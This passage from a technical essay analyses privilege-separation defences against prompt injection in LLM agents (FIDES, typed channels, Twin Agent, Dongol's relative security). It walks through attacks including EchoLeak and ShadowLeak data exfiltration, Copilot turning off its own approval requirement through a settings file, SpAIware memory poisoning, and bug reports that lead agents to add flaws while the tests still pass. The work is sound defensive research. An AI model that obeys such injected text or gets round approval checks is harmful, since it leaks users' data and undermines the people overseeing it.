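5. The main model creates the event from that variable without opening it.

The yes or no in step 3 came from the emails, so strictly it makes the conversation untrusted. But FIDES also labels values by type and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers through fixed lists to free text. A policy can therefore permit the calendar event, because only one bit of information from the emails has reached the main model.

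Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with the policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without the policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policy, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases the benchmark misjudged. The policy therefore provides the security, and hiding data in variables recovers some of the tasks the policy would otherwise block. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1.

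The zero is partly due to how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack in the benchmark could arrive through a trusted field. A developer has to choose labels without knowing the attacks. The researchers also tested a version without the restricted answer types, so the results don't show how well one-bit answers work. And the policy controls only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from the order of the calls.

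Costa and colleagues count 20 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks in which the correct next step depends on the data's content. Many of these are banking tasks in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of them by design, because opening the file makes the conversation untrusted.

### Values from a fixed set

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, start from the OpenSSH design and let the quarantined agent send the privileged agent only four types of value:

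- an integer
- a floating-point number, which can have a fractional part
- a Boolean, meaning true or false
- an enum, meaning one item from a list that the developer wrote in advance

The quarantined agent can combine these values in records and short lists. The model provider's software forces the agent's output into the chosen format. The argument for security is that an attacker can't write an instruction with these types. An enum can contain words, but only those the developer chose.

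This argument holds only if each message is limited in size. A long list of integers could encode text as character codes, which is why Jacob and colleagues keep lists short. A single integer with no upper limit could also carry text, since a 198-digit number can encode any text of 100 characters. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) prevents this by requiring a minimum and a maximum for every number. It permits free text only after the user has seen the question, the source and the proposed answer.

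Jacob and colleagues built three agents in which the privileged side has to learn something from untrusted text.

The shopping agent chooses a product on a simulated website. An attacker writes a review to make the agent reject the right product. In the protected version, the quarantined agent reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10 that rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged agent gets the median of each score and the number of reviews, so a single hostile review among many has little effect.

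The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email, and an attacker tries to get the private details of the user's other appointments. The quarantined agent converts the attacker's emails into a list of proposed times, chosen from the one-hour slots in a week. It stores the meeting's description in a variable that the privileged agent can't read, so this design uses both fixed types and opaque references.

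The bug-fixing agent is closest to the log reader. It repairs real faults from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of issues from open-source projects, and the attacker's text in the bug report tells it to create an unrelated file. The protected version works in four steps:

1. The quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes for the fix, and a list of code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a role from a fixed list, and the first and last line.
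2. A planner that hasn't read the report uses these values and a clean copy of the code to write three possible plans.
3. A judge model that has read the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the values from step 1 and the chosen plan, and writes the patch in another clean copy.

The plans are in ordinary English, but this is safe because the planner has read nothing that the attacker wrote. These are the results:

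| Agent and model | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Attack success, without and with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |

For shopping and scheduling, the privileged agent can get nearly everything it needs from a few numbers. But a bug report often explains what the program should have done, which a list of files and line numbers can't express. The defended agent therefore fixed about a third fewer bugs.

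The zeros follow from the design, and the tests only confirm that the researchers built it correctly. The design assumes that hostile text can reach the privileged agent only through the quarantined agent. But the privileged agent also reads the source code directly, so an injection in a code comment would bypass the quarantined agent.

Under this design, the log reader could no longer submit a patch that removes the parser's length check. It could only specify a region of the parser and a type of bug, and the parent's side would write its own patch. The developer would have to design a new set of allowed values by hand for each kind of task. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for development and needed considerable testing to design theirs.

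### Messages of a hundred characters

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text but limits its length. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the bug report, but can't take any action. The Safe Agent has the tools but can't read the report. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 in the AgentDojo tests.

A hint can be this short because the Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far. The hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent lacks for its next step, not summarise the report. If the Safe Agent is already looking at the right file, for example, a function name may be enough.

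The security of the length limit depends on the observation that successful injections against current models tend to be long. A language model also checks each hint and blocks any that look suspicious, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints only as background information.

Against fixed attacks that weren't written for this design, it did well:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, ordinary agent and Twin Agent | Attack success, ordinary agent and Twin Agent |
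| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 10.0% → 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

DecodingTrust-Agent is a set of simulated business applications. The researchers used 60 of its tasks, so 3.3% means two successful attacks.

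On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed only 30.9% of tasks with the same model, although the researchers had reduced its retries to save money. Twin Agent's average doesn't show one large drop on the Slack tasks, where its success rate was 66.7%, compared with 90.5% for the ordinary agent.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the design. They first used a second model to search for hints that would make the Safe Agent delete a file or write a particular one. The search revised each hint up to 100 times in response to the Safe Agent's behaviour and produced 20 candidates. None of them worked when the Safe Agent had to respond just once. The researchers then added text to the bug reports to make the Explore Agent forward one of these hints. It did so every time, so the Explore Agent was fully compromised.

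In complete runs, the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). A complete run has many steps, so the attacker gets many chances to send the hint. The detector blocked every malicious hint in 175 runs and let at least one through in the other 57. In most of those 57, the Safe Agent checked the hint against the code and went on to look for the real bug. About one in five of them ended in the attacker's action, so the detector was the main barrier.

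Hu and colleagues repeated the 11 successful attacks five times each, and none worked again. They conclude that the successes were random. They may be right, but an attacker can also retry, and at a 4.7% success rate per report, 15 independent attempts have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. A stronger attack might succeed more often, since the researchers didn't optimise their hints over complete runs because of the cost.

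They also varied the maximum hint length from 50 to 200 characters and tried hints with no limit. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs, but also made attacks more successful. The experiment used only 20 bugs to measure task success and ten attack searches for each setting, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

With limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent, but a developer can add it to an existing agent without designing a set of values for each task. The design itself enforces only the length limit and the separation of the two agents. Researchers can only test experimentally whether the Safe Agent resists a hostile hint, and Hu and colleagues say the design offers no formal guarantees.

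### Capacity and danger

Hu and colleagues treat the security of such a channel as a question of how much information it can carry. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the standard formula for a channel without noise. If N different messages can come out of it, each message carries at most

C = log₂ N

bits. A week in the calendar test has seven days of nine one-hour slots, which makes 63. Two scores from 0 to 10 have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. The ASCII character set has 95 printable characters, including the space, so each character carries about 6.57 bits.

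| Message | Possible messages | Capacity in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yes or no | 2 | 1.0 |
| One of 63 calendar slots | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| 100 printable ASCII characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |
| The log reader's report of 2,000 characters | 95²⁰⁰⁰ | 13,140 |

These figures are for one message. A list of five calendar slots can carry about 30 bits. Thirty hints of 100 characters each can carry about 19,700 bits, which is more than the log reader's whole report can carry.

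A channel with a small capacity is easier to test. A developer can give the parent all 121 possible pairs of scores and see what it does with each. There are 95¹⁰⁰ possible hints, too many to try, so a test of short messages can cover only a sample.

But capacity alone doesn't measure danger, because an injection works only if the parent reads the message and treats it as an instruction. A CaMeL variable can hold a million characters of hostile text without affecting the parent's plan, because the planner never reads it. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, the bug-fixing agent's list of ten code regions with a bug category and a size carries about 326 bits, half as much as a hint. But the parent uses those bits as file and line numbers, and would have to decode them into a sentence before it could obey them.

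A small capacity can also be dangerous. If the parent publishes a release whenever the subagent answers yes, a compromised subagent needs only one bit to trigger a release. The length experiment is still useful because Hu and colleagues changed only the length. It supports shortening English messages, but it doesn't show that 657 bits of English are as safe as 657 bits of line numbers.

### The cost in bug fixing

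Researchers have tested three of these channels on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5.2, including one with no communication at all, which Hu and colleagues used for comparison:

| What the agent that edits the code receives | Bugs fixed, without and with the defence | Attack success with the defence | Basis for the security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the bug report | 61.2% → 0.0% | 0.0% | Construction |
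| Categories, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 0.0% | Construction |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 61.2% → 62.5% | 0.0% for fixed attacks, 4.7% for adaptive ones | Measurement |

The two papers used different selections of bugs, 180 in one and 232 in the other, so small differences between the rows mean little. The large differences do show that an agent can't fix a bug if it knows nothing about the report, and that agents fix substantially fewer bugs with fixed types than with short hints.

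For the coding assistant, the choice depends on what the agent receiving the message can do. A failure rate of 4.7% may be acceptable if that agent works in a container without credentials and a person reviews every patch. If the agent holds the deployment token, fixed types are safer, though the assistant will fix fewer bugs and a compromised subagent can still put false values in the permitted fields.

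## What a compromised subagent can still obtain through permitted requests

If the first four premises hold, a compromised log reader can do harm only through its permitted requests. The stranger's injection still controls every argument in those requests. Premise 5 requires that even the worst arguments do only tolerable harm.

A captured OpenSSH worker can still get a host signature, open network connections and use up the server's resources, which the 2003 paper by Provos and colleagues leaves out of its scope. They hoped that an attacker who exploited an error in the worker would only deny service to himself. MIT CSAIL adds that a captured worker could send spam or attack other machines, and suggests limiting its memory and number of processes. Most administrators can accept these risks because the attacker still can't log in as somebody else or change the server's files. A subagent's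 permitted requests are more useful to an attacker because they can lead to a changed file, a purchase or a message.

### False values in permitted fields

A channel with fixed types keeps out instructions but not false values. In the bug-fixing agent that Jacob and colleagues built, a compromised quarantined agent can give the number of the wrong file, and the privileged agent may then edit working code and leave the bug in place. In their calendar agent, the quarantined agent can return times the other person never proposed.

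Using the median review score gives the shopping agent some protection. If five honest reviews score a product 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8. Adding one hostile review with a score of 0 leaves the median at 8, and an attacker needs six such reviews to bring it down to 0. If a product has only one review, whoever wrote it controls the score, although the privileged agent can give such a small sample less weight.

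One false yes-or-no answer can be enough to release private data. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol models a shop's support desk. A program holds a customer's credential and order details, and asks a quarantined model whether an incoming email contains the credential. If the model answers yes, the program replies with the order details. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model answers yes. The answer has the right type, and the same email works for every customer.

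Dongol based this case on Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard accounts with secret access codes. The text "[correct password]" got past 43 of these prompts, which used 36 different codes. Dongol selected these prompts as examples, so they don't show how common the weakness is. The fix is for the model only to extract a credential from the email, without having seen the right one, and for ordinary code to compare the two.

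### Patches that pass the tests

In the log reader's hostile run, the patch that removes the parser's length check also makes the failing test pass. If the parent or a person approves it, the harness writes it to the repository with the parent's permissions, and the next deployment puts it on the live servers. The attacker can then send an overlong header. The log reader needed only PROPOSE_PATCH for this, and used it as the developer intended.

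*Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) states the attacker's aim mathematically. Let T be the project's tests, each consisting of an input x and an expected output y, and let P be the patched program. The attacker looks for a bug report that leads the agent to write a patch for which

P(x) = y for every (x, y) in T

but P does what the attacker wants on some other input x*. Here x* is the overlong header. Passing tests are good evidence against accidental errors, but weak evidence against an attacker who can choose an input that the tests don't cover.

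Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, measured how often hostile bug reports lead a repair agent to introduce security flaws. They wrote five hostile versions of each of 150 real bug reports. Every version keeps the original bug and adds a plausible requirement that would introduce a flaw, such as weak hashing or a way to run arbitrary commands. In one case, from the astronomy library Astropy, a false error trace and an extra requirement led the agent to write a patch that fixed the real bug and passed the tests, but also added a function that runs any command it finds in a certain environment variable.

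With three models (GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R), an average of 51.7% of attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw. Trad and colleagues measured this rate using only reports that had already worked on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The flaws take their input from environment variables, which an outsider usually can't set, so an attacker would often need a second weakness to exploit them. However, these agents were only following a misleading report, whereas a log reader under an attacker's full control could write the flaw itself and hide it better.

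### Files that the parent later reads or runs

Under the log reader's table, the monitor stores the patch and the container shares no files with the parent. Suppose the developer lets the container write to the project's test script folder so that later runs can reuse the scripts. The compromised subagent adds a line to one script. When the parent next runs the tests in its own shell, that line reads the deployment token and deploys the attacker's code.

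This is a new channel, because the log reader never had to make a request that the monitor could refuse. Premise 2 therefore fails. If the log reader had to submit the altered script through PROPOSE_PATCH, the monitor would refuse it, because the script isn't part of a module the monitor had supplied.

A permitted write can also switch off the monitor's checks. Dongol analyses a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot needed the user's approval to run a command but not to write a file in the workspace, and one of those files held its settings. An injection in a source file made the agent turn off the approval requirement and then run a command. Since version 1.104, the VS Code editor has required the user's approval before the agent edits the workspace's settings files.

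Sometimes the agent only has to read the file for an attack to work. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models an attack called SpAIware, in which a web page makes ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction makes ChatGPT display an image whose address contains the user's messages. Starting a new conversation doesn't help, because every later conversation loads the instruction from memory. Dongol's fix is to withdraw the same tools when the agent loads its memory as when it reads an untrusted web page.

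OpenSSH once had a shared area too, for the state of its compression library. MIT CSAIL point out that a compromised worker could have corrupted this area, but the monitor passed the data on without reading it. The new worker that read it had only the permissions of a user who had just logged in, so the attacker would have gained little. Corrupted data is much more dangerous when the reader is a parent with a shell and a deployment token. The harness should treat every file that the log reader can change as part of its report, and run any script among those files in a container without credentials.

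### Leaks through planned actions

Suppose the coding assistant finishes each job by posting the log reader's explanation as a public comment on the bug report. The log reader has a copy of the parser's private source code. A compromised log reader can again misuse an existing channel by putting up to 2,000 characters of that code in the explanation, which the harness will publish as part of the plan.

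*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data by sending one email:

1. The wording of the email got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter.
2. Copilot followed the hidden instructions and put the user's data in the address of an image in its answer.
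3. It wrote the address in a form of Markdown, a simple text-formatting language, that Copilot's link filter missed.
4. The user's software fetched the image automatically through an approved Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded the request to the attacker.

The user didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

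The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent visit a web address containing data from the user's inbox. The request came from the service's computers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or company. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in controlled tests.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

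An assistant that answers email has to let strangers influence what it does and sometimes has to tell them private things, so a rule against all such influence would ban useful assistants. Dongol's two papers, both from November 2026, instead compare the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both agents follow the same plan under the same monitor, and a trusted planner writes that plan before either agent reads a stranger's text. The reference agent's model uses the text as data but never obeys instructions in it. In the real agent, the attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when.

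*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* is about leaks. Let s be the user's secrets and a the attacker's text. Let O(s, a) be what the attacker can observe of the real agent, and V(s, a) the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the real agent leaks the difference between two secrets if, for some text a,

O(s₁, a) ≠ O(s₂, a)

Dongol calls the agent relatively secure if, for every such leak, there is some text a′ for which

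V(s₁, a′) ≠ V(s₂, a′)

For example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that tells the assistant to send the calendar doesn't count as an attack, because a stranger could have got it by requesting a meeting. The injection would count if it also made the assistant add a password reset code.

This test can miss leaks because a′ can differ for each pair of secrets. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a code once and replies "right" or "wrong". For any two codes, some guess distinguishes them. An injection that makes the real agent send the whole code therefore passes the test, although an honest stranger would learn much less from one guess.

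*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* adds a test of what the agent does. Let t be the trusted inputs, such as the user's request, and let R be the ordered record of these inputs and the agent's actions. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever the attacker's text a changes this record, some text a′ gives the reference agent the same record:

R_V(t, a′) = R_O(t, a)

Dongol gives the example of an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that adds a second payment to Mallory fails the test, because the reference agent makes only one payment, but one that changes the payee to Mallory passes, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice had named Mallory.

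The strictest property, relative robustness, also requires the reference agent to reproduce each leak and the accompanying actions in the same runs. The support desk fails only this test. An honest email with the right credential gets the same reply as the injection, but no single honest email gets the details of two customers with different credentials. These are some of the verdicts:

| Design or attack | No new leaks | No new actions | Both in the same runs |
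| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability monitor that withdraws tools at the first untrusted text | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Dual LLM without tags | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Dual LLM with tags on private data | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| EchoLeak | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Copilot's settings file | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Support desk | Holds | Holds | Fails |

A capability monitor keeps a set of tools that the agent may use. Dongol proves the first row for every plan, assuming that each injection makes a single tool call and that the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call and doesn't return any of them in the same session. The shared-file problem arises inside one agent if an injection can also change the plan's stored values, because it can then replace the text of a planned reply with a secret, which the plan will send.

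EchoLeak fails the first test because the same email leads to different image requests when the user's data is different. It passes the second because Copilot puts images in its answers anyway, and a legitimate email could have contained the same address, so a monitor that checks only for unexpected actions would miss it. Blocking image fetches stops the leak but also removes the images from legitimate emails. The dual LLM without tags also fails the first test and passes the second, because its leak, the reply that quotes Alice's notes, is an action the plan would take anyway.

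These results don't transfer directly to most parent agents. Dongol's framework needs a plan made before the agent reads any untrusted text, but a coding assistant usually chooses each step as it goes. The paper on leaks also excludes systems with several agents. A developer could still write a fixed plan for the parent and treat the log reader as a quarantined model whose answers the attacker controls.

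The comparison also doesn't detect flaws in the plan itself. If the plan is to deploy any patch that passes the tests, a false bug report could lead the reference agent to deploy a harmful patch too. The comparison would then show no attack, and Dongol thinks the developer should fix such a weakness in the plan.

### Whether false data counts as prompt injection

A stranger can cause the user the same financial loss either by putting an instruction to the agent in an invoice, such as "change the payee to Mallory", or by falsely naming Mallory in the invoice's payee field.

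Jacob and colleagues define prompt injection as any input that makes a model deviate from its task. They exclude misleading data from their threat model and call deception "arguably distinct from prompt injection", while accepting that it can cause harm. The distinction makes good practical sense because fixed types can keep an instruction out of a message but can't ensure that a line number is correct. Dongol defines attacks by their effects instead of their wording, so neither invoice counts as one.

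Attackers have no reason to keep to either definition. In experiments by Triedman and colleagues, false error messages often succeeded where direct instructions almost never did. The bug reports that Trad and colleagues wrote are hard to classify because they request a harmful change, but a bug-fixing agent is supposed to make the changes that bug reports request.

The definition determines what a reported attack rate of 0% covers. Jacob and colleagues counted a success differently for each of their agents:

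- **Bug fixing:** the patch contains an unrelated file that the injection requested. An edit to the wrong part of the code doesn't count.
- **Calendar:** an outgoing email contains a marker phrase from the user's private events. A false meeting time doesn't count.
- **Shopping:** the agent visits the right product's page but chooses another product in at least three of five trials. A false score that changed the purchase would count.

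The shopping result is therefore some evidence of protection against deception too, but only weak deception. The attacker controlled one review per product, and the injected text told the agent to click the back button and wasn't designed to produce a false score.

The 0% result for the bug-fixing agent shows that the injection couldn't add a file of the attacker's choice, but it doesn't measure how often a false explanation of a crash in the bug report would spoil the patch. Fixed types would probably stop many of the attacks by Trad and colleagues, because no field could carry the demand for an extra function. Their experiment didn't test this, because its agents read the whole bug report.

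### Verification, review and quotas

A monitor can verify a value if it has another source for it. It can look up a price in the shop's own database, or use code to check a credential. If the log reader blames certain lines of the parser, the monitor can run the failing test and record whether it executes those lines. This would catch a report that names an unrelated file, but wouldn't show that a patch is safe. Tests with randomly generated headers might expose the missing length check, because the attacker doesn't choose those inputs.

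When nobody can verify a value automatically, a reviewer can examine the result before it takes effect. Trad and colleagues tested automated reviewers on their hostile bug reports and the resulting patches:

| What examines the attack | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A language model reading the bug report | 62.3% |
| Programs that scan the patch for known kinds of flaw | 39.4% |
| A language model reading the patch | 55.4% |
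| A combination of these | 65.9% |

The combination still misclassified about a third of the cases. Of the flawed patches that passed the tests, the Semgrep scanner flagged 31.6% to 39.6%, depending on the model that wrote them, and the Bandit scanner flagged at most 13.2%. Adding the bug report as evidence improved the results, but the reviewing model then reads the attacker's words.

Review is therefore most useful where people can still reverse a mistake. The monitor can hold a patch for days, much as Kairos holds back uncertain effects, and the developer can remove the patch before deployment. Nobody can take back private source code once it appears in a public comment. In the comment, the developer could replace the log reader's explanation with a fixed sentence saying that a fix is available, and have the monitor fill in the version number.

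Quotas limit how often the subagent can use a request, but not what it uses the request for. In Dongol's cases, a quota of one call protects the user if the plan makes its own call before reading any untrusted text, because an injection then has no calls left to use. The harness should also limit the log reader's processor time, memory and model calls, because an attacker could otherwise run up a large bill.

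An injection can make a subagent fetch an approved page if one bit of a secret is 1 and do nothing if it is 0. Anyone who can see whether the fetch happened learns that bit, even though the request contains no private data. A quota can slow this leak considerably. If the quota allows one such fetch per run, and the attacker learns nothing from the fetch's timing, stealing a 128-bit key takes 128 runs.

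A quota on each subagent is less effective for patches. The log reader may submit only one patch, but the stranger can file five bug reports and so get five patches submitted. If Semgrep is the only reviewer and misses 60% of flawed patches, about three of the five will get past it. A limit on patches from each reporter would be better, although a stranger can open several accounts. Even a limit of one patch doesn't help if that patch removes the length check and somebody approves it.
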